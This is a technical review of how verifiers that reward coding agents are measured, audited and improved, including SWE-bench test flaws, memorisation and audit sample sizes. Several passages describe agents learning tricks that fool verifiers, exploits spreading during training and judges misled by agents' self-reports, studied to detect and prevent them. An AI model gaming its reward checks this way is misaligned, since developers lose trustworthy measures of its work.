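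A verifier's own scores can rise throughout a failed run, so a developer needs another measure. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger judge from another model family to score the same answers as the training judge every 20 steps. The paper looked for a widening gap between the two scores, because a constant gap might only mean that one judge is stricter. The comparison can fail if the agent's outputs mislead both judges, as happened in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe.

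Running the tests on a random sample of patches avoids relying on a second judge. Suppose a verifier gives every patch in a batch a 70% chance of being correct, but all of them are broken. The developer tests one in ten. In the method that Ameur and colleagues use, each untested patch counts as 0.7 and each tested patch as

0.7 + (test result − 0.7) / 0.1.

A tested patch that fails counts as 0.7 − 7 = −6.3. Nine untested patches at 0.7 each and one failed patch add up to 9 × 0.7 − 6.3 = 0, which is the true number of correct patches. The estimate is right on average even though the verifier is badly wrong, as long as the developer chooses which patches to test at random, with known probabilities.

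In simulations based partly on real data, this method kept the average bias below 0.3 percentage points for each of four agents. Reusing one set of error rates produced biases of up to 24.5 points. Measuring separate error rates for different kinds of attempt was a poor substitute because it needed so many labels. With 48 kinds, 600 labelled attempts adequately covered only 21% of an agent's attempts, and 4,800 covered only 80%.

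A good audit may need a large sample. To detect a rise in the false acceptance rate from 7% to 14% with 80% probability, a developer would need about 300 broken patches at each of the two points in training, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. The verifier's verdicts do little to reduce the testing needed to compare two versions of an agent. Li found that, with 80 tested issues, adding the judges' verdicts narrowed the 95% interval for the difference only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. But the environments can be reused at every checkpoint, and 80 of them would cost about $1,600 at the $19.66 each estimated earlier.

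An ordinary 95% interval becomes less reliable when it is recalculated repeatedly as results come in. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated one after every one of 3,000 attempts, it contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. A wider interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%. The wider interval's guarantee holds only while the agent stays the same, so each checkpoint in a training run needs its own audit.

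### Updating the verifier

If an audit shows that the verifier has become less accurate, retraining it on the agent's latest failures can go wrong when the verifier checks only part of what makes an answer correct. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show how this happens in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*.

Suppose a verifier perfectly detects whether a patch fixes the issue but cannot detect whether it breaks anything else. Let *q* be the share of failing patches that fix the issue but break something. The verifier ranks correct patches above all the other failures, but gives these the same score as correct patches, so its AUC is

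(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 0.5 = 1 − *q*/2.

If the agent learns to fix issues but still breaks other code, *q* might rise from 0.16 to 0.96. The AUC would then fall from 0.92 to 0.52, even though the verifier does its own task as well as before. Cieślak and Łubiński observed nearly the same fall with a verifier that checked the format of answers to maths problems.

If the verifier supplies the whole reward, its decline matters because it can no longer identify most of the remaining failures. Retraining it only on recent patches would be a mistake, since they contain few examples of the failures it already catches. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, retraining a verifier on recent outputs made it worse at its original task in every comparison. Keeping enough of the older kinds of failure in the training data prevented this.

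Shum and colleagues also found that varied training data helped their code verifiers. They trained versions of their reward model on attempts by the agents it would judge, by other models, or by both. On the stronger of two agents, the AUC was 0.727 after training on the agents' own attempts, 0.728 with other models' attempts and 0.751 with the mixture. All three versions had an AUC about 0.05 lower on this agent than on the weaker one. This fits Li's pattern, but two agents are too few to establish a trend.

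Using the same model as both agent and verifier may add another source of error. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing who had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own answers, even after controlling for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. If coding models behave similarly, replacing the verifier with the latest version of the agent could make some errors harder to detect.

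Retraining a verifier on known exploits can stop an agent from using them, but it may leave others. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained judges of maths answers on inputs the judges had wrongly accepted. This reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. When the researchers searched again, they still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

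## How reliable are the tests that verifiers are measured against?

Most accuracy figures for verifiers measure how often their verdicts match test results, which are sometimes wrong. Estimates of the share of passing SWE-bench patches that are wrong range from 8% to 20%, and perhaps a fifth of a strong agent's failing patches are valid. If errors are that common, a verifier that judged every patch correctly would score well below the 93% that Ugare and Chandra report, and a verifier that reproduced the tests' errors would outscore it.

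### Weak tests and over-specific tests

SWE-bench grades generated patches with tests that maintainers wrote to confirm their own fixes. A wrong patch can pass if the tests don't cover an input that would expose the fault. The tests can also be too specific and reject a valid patch because they require a detail that the issue doesn't specify.

The exercise django-10973 has a weak test. The task is to make Django pass the database password to the PostgreSQL client through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, so the gold patch converts the password with `str()`. The test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string. *SWE-ABS* identifies 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and still passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

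In pylint-4551, the issue is a request for a class-diagram tool to show Python's type hints. The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams but has no function of that name fails before any diagram test can run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this example and also describes tests of behaviour that the agent wasn't asked to implement. In sympy-18199, the pull request fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one of them.

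Even a sound test can produce a wrong grade if the grading program misreads the test log. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-bench's grading program mishandled log entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the sentence "Tests altering of the primary key." as the name of a test. Their corrected program changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that the original had marked as passing.

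### How many passing patches are wrong?

Estimates of how reliable the tests are depend on which patches researchers chose and how hard they looked for faults. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an early manual check of 251 patches from a single agent running on GPT-4.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the maintainers edited in the pull request. When the researchers ran every test file in the repository, 68 of the patches failed a test that the gold patch passed. They then asked a language model to write tests that either the agent's patch or the gold patch would pass, but not both, and ran each test 20 times to remove unstable ones. These tests showed that 260 patches behaved differently from the gold patch.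 After manually reviewing 77 of those patches, the researchers estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

Yu and colleagues also had a model write extra tests, and reviewed by hand every case where the gold patch and an agent's patch got different results. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. *SWE-ABS* searched more aggressively, using a model to write deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests that would catch them.

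| Source | Passing patches examined | Share found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *What's in a Benchmark?* | 251 from one early agent | 12.75% |
| Wang and colleagues, all existing tests | 877 from three agents | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, with generated tests and manual review | The same 877 | about 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | 584, only on the 26 tasks with inadequate tests | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 from the top 30 agents | 19.8% |

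The 15.7% applies only to tasks that Yu and colleagues had already found to be badly tested, so their method would give a lower rate for the whole benchmark. The 19.8% covers far more patches, but the model that wrote the new tests had seen the gold patch, so some tests may require details specific to that patch. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* researchers found such tests in 53 tasks and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. They reviewed only 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches by hand, so some of the rest may be valid.

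Weak tests also inflate some agents' scores more than others. Under the stronger tests, the top agent lost 16.6 points and fell to fifth place, while the second-place agent lost 12.0 points and rose to first.

Maintainers apply a stricter standard than any of these tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review two sets of patches. One set was 296 agent patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the tests. The other was 47 human patches that the maintainers' projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human patches.

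The published averages imply that the maintainers would merge about 37% of the passing agent patches, a little over half the rate for human patches. Maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, so the other 63% are not necessarily all faulty. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

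### How many failing patches are valid?

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%): 35.5% had over-specific tests, 18.8% tested behaviour that the description left out, and 5.1% had other problems. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI selected hard tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 362 of which OpenAI did not audit.

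OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the public set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). These totals include tasks with weak tests or misleading descriptions as well as tasks with over-specific tests.

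*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and fail-to-pass tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The paper flagged a task as over-specific only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the over-specific tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

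Flagged tasks could be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' excessive requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed. But loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failing patches passed.

If forced loosening accounts for 29 of the 61 percentage points, about 32% of the patches were valid, or roughly 23 for each of the 30 submissions. Live-SWE-agent, which wrote the patches behind the 93% result, failed 113 tasks, so 23 valid patches would be about 20% of its failures. These estimates are rough because nobody knows how many of the patches in that 29% were wrong.

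METR's maintainers found far fewer valid patches that the tests had rejected. They reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could still be as high as 18%. METR also used older agents, whose failing patches are probably more often actually wrong, and required patches to be fit to merge, not just to work.

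Over-specific tests affect training as well as evaluation. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training task in which a program's help text omits an option. The test requires the function that prints the help text to return it instead. A language model checking the task added the missing option, confirmed that the help text showed it, and received a reward of zero. Reward models trained on results like this learn to reject working patches.

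### How label errors limit measured accuracy

Ugare and Chandra used 100 patches that passed the tests and 100 that failed. About 15 of the passing patches would probably fail the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*. If those 15 are wrong and every other test result is right, a perfect judge would disagree with the tests on 15 of the 200 patches. Its measured accuracy would be 92.5%, slightly below the reported 93%.

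The verifier agreed with the tests on 93% of patches and disagreed on 14, but this agreement rate is only weak evidence of how often its verdicts were correct. A verdict is wrong if it agrees with a wrong test result or disagrees with a right one.

- If all 14 disagreements are on wrongly labelled patches, the verifier is wrong about only one patch, and its true accuracy is 99.5%.
- If none of them are, the verifier is wrong about 14 + 15 = 29 patches, and its true accuracy is 85.5%.

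Suppose that 20 of the 100 failing patches are also valid, as in the rough estimate above. The table compares a perfect judge with a verifier that correctly predicts the test result for 93% of each kind of patch. Counts are rounded to whole patches.

| Patches | Number | Accepted by the perfect judge | Accepted by the test predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, pass the tests | 85 | 85 | 79 |
| Wrong, pass the tests | 15 | 0 | 14 |
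| Wrong, fail the tests | 80 | 0 | 6 |
| Correct, fail the tests | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| **Agreement with the tests** | | **82.5%** | **93%** |
| **Right about the patch** | | **100%** | **77.5%** |

The test predictor's published accuracy is more than ten points higher than the perfect judge's, even though a fifth of the patches the predictor accepts are wrong. A developer who chose between them by published accuracy would therefore pick the one that is worse at judging code.

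Agreement with the tests is the right measure if a developer wants to reproduce the rewards of an existing training run at lower cost, but a poor one if the aim is to train agents that write correct patches. Verifiers that can read the tests have an advantage on this measure because they can see which unfair requirements a patch has to meet. A verifier that reads only the issue cannot tell that pylint's test requires a function called `get_annotation`.

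Label errors also shrink the Youden index. If 15% of passing patches are wrong and 20% of failing ones are valid, the perfect judge accepts 85% of passing patches and 20% of failing ones, and its measured index is 0.65 instead of 1. For other judges, as long as their mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes,

measured index = true index × 0.65.

Correcting for label errors of this size would raise the median indices that Li measured from 0.19–0.38 to about 0.29–0.58. The actual correction is probably smaller, because many of Li's agents were weaker and adjusting for disputed test results lowered the judges' false acceptance rates by only a few points. Label errors therefore cannot explain most of the difficulty of judging a patch without a reference.

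### Valid patches that differ from the gold patch

Comparing a patch with the gold patch avoids some gaps in the tests, but it assumes that the gold patch defines the right behaviour. This assumption can fail, as it does in the exercise sympy-23262. A function in SymPy, a mathematics library, writes Python containers out as code, and it was leaving out the comma that Python requires in a one-element tuple. An agent's patch adds the comma only to one-element tuples. The gold patch adds it to every tuple, so the code that Wang and colleagues print would turn an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The agent's patch correctly produces `()`, but a verifier that required identical behaviour would reject it.

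Equivalence modulo tests solves this problem by ignoring every difference that no test reaches, including harmful ones. In sympy-22714, creating a point with evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. The gold patch corrects the check. One agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts points with imaginary coordinates. No test in the benchmark tries such a point, so the two patches count as equivalent.

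Neither standard shows clearly whether many ordinary patches are correct. In the sample of 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the gold patch, Wang and colleagues judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, even with the issue, the tests and both patches available. If the sample is typical, about one in five of all passing patches would be similarly unclear. A strict comparison with the gold patch would reject all of these unclear patches, while equivalence modulo tests would accept them.

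In 36 of the 77 cases, the agent's patch and the gold patch made the same change in different ways. In 21, the agent's patch changed something extra, often by handling more kinds of input, and in only four did it lack a change that the gold patch made. Issue reports rarely specify such details. According to the report for django-16667, for example, a date field should not crash when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix fails if it returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates.

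Aggarwal and Hu found that two judges agreed more often when shown the gold patch, but their detection of over-specific tests did not measurably improve on 138 tasks. When verifiers share a gold patch, greater agreement may therefore show only that they have adopted the same standard.

### Memorised tasks

OpenAI tested whether models had memorised SWE-bench tasks by having GPT-5 question three models about each task in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or descriptions word for word. One was Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the 93% result. When asked about a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, it named the file and function and quoted both the code that the fix removed and the comment above it. OpenAI gives examples but does not report how often the models could do this.

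*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such recall is. People revealed each issue piece by piece to a model that had no access to the repository, and checked whether it volunteered details it had not yet seen. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. In earlier work cited by *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file from memory up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with at most 53% for other repositories.

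Chen and colleagues then disguised the repositories by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some of the code near the bug, without changing what the programs do. The share of tasks solved by four agent models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall was on 300 tasks that the researchers had selected for strong signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the decline in the three models for which they tested each change separately.

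Odd new names could make any repository harder to understand, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the models tested. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the new names. This is only weak evidence that memorisation was the cause, because GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have been only four or five tasks.

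None of these experiments measured verifiers, but they suggest that memorization would help a verifier most when it isn't given the gold patch. It could have memorized the fix and use it as a reference. Its accuracy would then overstate its performance on new issues, which have no fix to memorize.

Memorisation can also help a verifier predict unfair test results. The tests for django-14725 require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly mention. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A verifier that had memorised the same detail could reject a valid patch for lacking `edit_only`, and the benchmark would count that verdict as correct. Memorisation can therefore raise a verifier's measured accuracy while making it worse at judging whether a patch is valid.

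Familiar names also make the relevant code easier to find, which could help even a verifier that has the gold patch. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 in the disguised repository, and submitted the same patch both times. A verifier limited to 100 steps, like Ugare and Chandra's, could reach that limit before it traced the relevant calls in an unfamiliar project.

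Newer models may have memorised more. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents rebuilt public programs from written specifications. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks in which more than half of the 12-token sequences in their code also appeared in the original program, while eight other models had none. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it screened three SWE-bench collections for signs of memorisation and excluded the suspect tasks from its headline scores. Researchers could report verifier accuracy with the same exclusions, or run the verifier on Chen and colleagues' disguised repositories, which remove familiar names without changing the test results.

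## Can selective testing or machine-checked reasoning catch the remaining errors?

If a developer runs tests only on patches where a verifier has low confidence, the tests will miss errors in its high-confidence verdicts. Checking the verifier's reasoning by machine can catch those errors too, but the published trial is small, and the check also rejected correct verdicts. With either method, the developer still has to test a random sample of patches to estimate how many errors remain.

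### Combining test results with a verifier's score

In *R2E-Gym* (2025), Jain, Singh and colleagues had an agent make 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of them. The researchers then compared two ways of choosing an attempt without the benchmark's hidden tests.

The test-based verifier used the project's existing tests and new ones written by a second agent. It kept only the patches that did best on the existing tests and scored each by the number of new tests it passed. The execution-free verifier was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the whole attempt and estimated the probability that it was correct. The test-based verifier selected a correct patch for 43.7% of issues, and the execution-free verifier did so for 42.8%.

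On most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches, so scores often tied. Many new tests did not reproduce the bug or failed even on the gold patch. On a few issues, up to 10% of the new tests were "toxic", meaning that incorrect patches passed them and correct ones failed.

The model's probabilities rarely tie, but the agent's account of its own work can mislead the model. In one failed SymPy attempt that the model accepted, its attention concentrated on passages where the agent said the fix had worked. These accounts are still informative on average. A version trained without the agent's thoughts chose correctly for 41.4% of issues, and one given only the patch did so for 37.6%.

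The hybrid verifier first discards all but the *n* patches that the model rates highest, then computes

hybrid score = number of new tests passed + model's probability.

Since the probability lies between 0 and 1, it mainly breaks ties between patches that pass equally many tests. This method resolved 51.0% of issues, about 36 more issues than the tests alone. Without the first step, it resolved 49.8%, which suggests that discarding weak patches early limits the damage from toxic tests. SWE-RM's hybrid reward similarly adds a model's score to a test result during training.

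Generating the new tests can cost more than running them. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) puts the cost of generating six candidate tests at $1.50 to $2.50 per issue. At the 0.16 cents per average test run estimated earlier, $1.50 would pay for more than 900 runs.

Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation such combinations need. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) had the open agent DeepSWE-Preview make 16 attempts at each issue. Producing the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and verifying them took about 1,050,000, mainly because a language model reread every attempt before discarding half. The researchers replaced that reading with scores computed from the agent's internal activations, recorded while it worked. Verification then took 62% fewer tokens, and the share of issues resolved went from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference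 of four issues.

The language model's expensive first reading was only slightly better than random selection. Among issues with at least one correct attempt, the half of the attempts that the model kept included a correct one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for a random half.

*TEX* (Gokul, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) runs more tests instead. Four agents each write a patch and a test, every test runs on every patch, and the agents revise their work after seeing the results. A test that fails on all four patches may be too strict, and a patch that fails most of the tests is probably wrong. Three rounds cost 12 times as much as a single agent. The share of valid tests rose from 77.4% to 84.1% after one round, but only to 84.4% after three. The share of correct patches rose from 57.8% to 59.8%. The researchers suggest stopping early on issues where the agents agree.

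### A cascade with stated thresholds

A cascade similarly saves tests by letting the verifier decide the patches it is confident about and testing only the rest. The invented verifier from the first section shows the trade-off. It gave a score of 0.95 to 28 correct and 3 incorrect patches, 0.70 to 9 correct and 9 incorrect ones, and 0.20 to 3 correct and 48 incorrect ones. Suppose scoring a patch costs 3.6 cents and testing it costs 28 cents, as for the Linux kernel patches discussed earlier, and the tests are always right.

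| Rule | Patches tested | False acceptances (of 60) | False rejections (of 40) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everything, no verifier | 100 | 0 | 0 | $28.00 |
| Accept at 0.70 or above, no tests | 0 | 12 | 3 | $3.60 |
| Accept at 0.95, reject at 0.20, test the rest | 18 | 3 | 3 | $8.64 |
| Accept at 0.95, test the rest | 69 | 3 | 0 | $22.92 |
| Reject at 0.20, test the rest | 49 | 0 | 3 | $17.32 |

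Testing only the 18 uncertain patches removes nine of the twelve false acceptances for about $5. The other three scored 0.95, so they are never tested. The last rule may be worth its higher price in training, because a patch earns a reward only after passing a test. An agent therefore cannot gain a reward by fooling the verifier alone, although it can still exploit weak tests.

Companies already use cascades outside training. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes one whose last stage is human review. An AI-generated bulk edit skips that stage only if it satisfies fixed rules, has a low enough risk score and passes a language model's review. Some edits made by deterministic scripts bypass all three checks.

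If *v* is the price of a score, *r* the price of a test and *t* the share of patches tested, a cascade costs less than testing everything only when

*v* < (1 − *t*) × *r*.

Selective testing doesn't save money when an ordinary test run costs 0.16 cents, because even a single model call costs 0.4 cents. For a 15-minute test suite that costs 2.6 cents to run, making one model call per patch and testing only 18% of patches would cost an average of 0.87 cents per patch, about two-thirds less than testing every patch.

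A cascade saves few environments, because it needs an environment for every task with at least one uncertain patch. If each patch has an 18% chance of needing a test, a task with eight attempts needs an environment with probability 1 − 0.82⁸, or 80%. With 24 attempts, the probability is 99%. Uncertain patches probably cluster on the same issues, which would lower both numbers. When a repository cannot be built, the developer has to drop its uncertain patches or trust the verifier.

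### Why calibration determines the saving

Choosing the thresholds in the table requires knowing how many patches with each score are correct. Without that information, a developer might treat the scores as probabilities and skip the test whenever the implied chance of error is at most 10%, accepting patches that score 0.90 or above and rejecting those that score 0.10 or below. The 51 patches that scored 0.20 would then all be tested, although 94% of them are incorrect, and the cascade would run 69 tests for $22.92. With the calibrated scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.06, the cascade would run 18 tests for $8.64 under the same rule.

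Overconfidence does more harm. If the middle group scored 0.92 instead of 0.70, the rule would accept all 18 patches in that group without testing them, and false acceptances would rise from 3 to 12. The patches stay in the same order in all three cases, so the AUC doesn't change.

Developers can also choose thresholds from labelled examples. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade in which JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns only probabilities, passed its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold by its estimated accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it by the lower end of a confidence interval for accuracy cut that risk to about 5%.

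The saving depended heavily on the task. On 1,610 pairs of answers, mostly from a general preference benchmark, the cascade passed 31% on to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets, it passed on 74% and saved only a quarter of the cost. Patches may be closer to the harder sets, since JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13 points on code.

A second language model is also a weaker safeguard than a test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that language-model judges repeated about 96% of JEV's most confident mistakes, whereas about 50% would be expected if the errors were independent. Tests have faults too, but a model's misreading of the code is less likely to affect them.

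Some methods choose thresholds that guarantee a limit on the error rate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), such a method could automatically decide a smaller share of answers when a stronger model had written them. With a 20% error limit, the best judge could decide only 53% of the stronger model's answers to one set of questions. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a similar guarantee that holds only if the labelled cases and the new ones are exchangeable. In practice, this means they must come from the same mix, which reinforcement learning changes with every update.

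### Running only some of the tests

Developers can also run only some of the tests on each patch. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) describes a model trained on one company's test history. The model selected 15% of the tests, which included 97% of the failing ones. This shortens slow test runs but requires past test results and an environment where the tests can run.

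Reading the code alone is a poor way to choose which tests to run. In *FastCI* (2026), a language model asked to select the tests affected by a change selected only 54.6% of them, because it could not trace the full execution paths of long tests in a large codebase. Ugare and Chandra's template relies on a similar judgement, since the verifier may skip existing tests it considers unaffected.

### Turning an argument into facts a program can check

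A semi-formal certificate is ordinary prose, so a false step in it can go unnoticed. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) convert such an argument into logical facts and let a program check whether the conclusion follows. For questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent, the method has three steps:

1. A language-model agent searches the code, collects the relevant parts and gives a verdict with an explanation.
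2. A model writes facts in a fixed vocabulary. They record where each variable gets its value, which conditions control that step and which functions compute the result. The model repeats this up to five times to add missing facts.
3. Soufflé, a program that evaluates logical rules, checks whether every relevant variable ends with an equivalent value in both versions.

Soufflé treats each function as a black box, so it counts two results as equal only if the same function produced them from equal inputs. In one example, the original code called `has_value()` on a session object, while the new code called `IsEmpty()` and negated the result. The agent assumed that the two functions were opposites and declared the versions equivalent, even when the researchers showed it the definitions, which differ. Soufflé rejected the verdict because the facts contained two different function names.

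In another example, one version recorded a cache's size only after checking that memory was available, and the other recorded it before the check. The agent assumed the calling code would handle the difference. The facts showed that the assignment depended on the check in only one version, and Soufflé again reported a difference.

The researchers tested the method on 20 pairs, mostly from code-review questions and memory-safety changes in C. The agent was wrong about eight of them. The counts below come from the paper's tables.

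| | Agent alone | Agent's facts checked by Soufflé |
|---|---|---|
| Non-equivalent pairs accepted | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Equivalent pairs rejected | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Youden index | 0.25 | 0.38 |

All six errors the check caught were false "equivalent" verdicts, which would reward broken patches. But it also rejected three correct "equivalent" verdicts, including one where a developer had replaced a `switch` statement with an equivalent chain of `if` statements. The researchers chose 15 of the 20 pairs because their vocabulary could fully describe them, so a random sample would probably produce more such rejections.

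Independently written patches would be a harder test. For the Django date issue, `str(year % 100).zfill(2)` gives the same two digits as the working patch, but the black-box rule would reject it because it uses different functions. If used as a training reward, the check would favour patches that use the same functions as the gold patch.

The larger gap is that nothing checks the facts against the code. If the model records a false fact, Soufflé can correctly derive a false conclusion from it. Sistla and colleagues suggest that compilers or static-analysis tools could supply the true facts, but leave this to future work.

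### Proofs for real issues

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal specification and a machine-checked proof to all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A specification states what the code must do on every allowed input. In one Matplotlib issue, the library cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's limits from a simplified set of points. The specification requires that every point lie within the limits and that each limit touch at least one point. A proof shows that the code meets these requirements for all sets of points, while a test checks only a few.

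The proofs model only the new or changed code in each repository, on average two functions and 14 lines per issue. Unchanged functions that this code calls appear as axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. The researchers checked these axioms only by running the real functions on many inputs. They also applied the method to the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix covers nine functions and 146 lines, and succeeded on 242 of 266. Most of the other tasks involved only renaming or moving code, so there was no change in behaviour to specify.

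The proof also applies to a translation of the fix into the proof checker's language, not to the Python patch itself. The evidence that the two match comes from judgements by language models and, for the reference solutions, from comparisons on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Building the specifications required the gold patch, the tests and Docker containers, so *SWE-PROOF* does not remove the need for execution environments.

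New tests can expose errors that the existing tests miss. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the existing tests for 85.0% of issues. For each of these patches, a model then searched for a new test that the gold patch would pass and the agent's patch would fail. After this search, only 58.2% of issues still had an accepted patch. The search ruled out 134 of the 425 passing patches (32%). Ma and colleagues report this as 26.8% of passing patches, but 26.8% is the share of all issues. Some of the 134 may be valid, since an issue often leaves open the details on which two patches differ.

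Opus resolved about 95% of issues when given a correct specification, but did no better with specifications it wrote itself than with none. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by language models. The most common fault, found in 42.5%, was covering too little of the required behaviour. A verifier that accepted any patch with a valid proof would therefore accept some that are proved correct on one function but wrong on another.

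### How large an audit must be

A developer can measure the false acceptance rate by running the tests on a random sample of patches and finding what share of the failing ones the verifier accepted. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false acceptance in *M* independent failing patches is (1 − *p*)^*M*. At a rate of 2%, this chance first falls below 5% at 149 patches, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes at least 149 failing patches with no false acceptance. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses the same calculation to bound how many faulty programs a test would miss.

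| Rate to rule out | Failing patches needed with no false acceptance | With one false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The developer has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding patches until the result looks good would weaken the guarantee. Ugare and Chandra's 100 failing patches were too few to establish a 2% limit, since even with no false acceptances they would have shown only that the false acceptance rate was below 3%.

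A good verifier can easily fail such an audit. With a true false-acceptance rate of 1%, it would have only a 22% chance of accepting none of the 149 failing patches. The audit must also test patches that turn out to pass, so finding 149 failures takes about 373 test runs for an agent that resolves 60% of issues. With one patch per issue, the environments would cost about $7,300 at $19.66 each, or $52 at 14 cents each.

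Sampling several patches from each issue would require fewer environments but provide less information. If errors among eight patches from the same issue were as strongly correlated as Xin found for maths problems, 149 patches grouped this way would provide about as much information as 32 independent ones. Finding no errors would then only put the error rate below about 9%.

### Why one audit is not enough

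An audit's result applies only to the agent that wrote the sampled patches. Suppose that one failing patch in 1,000 contains a trick that always fools the verifier. A sample of 149 failing patches would miss the trick 86% of the time. If training later spread the trick to 30% of failing patches, the false acceptance rate would be at least 30%, but the old audit would still show zero. Li found that, even without such a trick, judges accept more of a stronger agent's failing patches on the same issues.

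The developer therefore needs a new random sample from each checkpoint whose rewards matter. If a verifier is at the 2% limit in all ten audits, and each audit uses 95% confidence, there could be up to a 40% chance of approving it at least once. Keeping that total risk at 5% would take 263 failing patches per audit. Measuring a change between two versions of the agent requires different sample sizes.

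An average can also hide poor performance on one group of patches. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of failing Python patches and 12% of failing C++ patches, and one failing patch in 20 is in C++, the overall rate is about 1.6%. An agent that moved on to C++ tasks would then receive far more false rewards than the audit suggested. Difficulty matters for the same reason. As an agent improves, a larger share of its failures are on hard issues, where judges are more lenient. Repositories also differ in how familiar the model is with their code and how many outside libraries they use.

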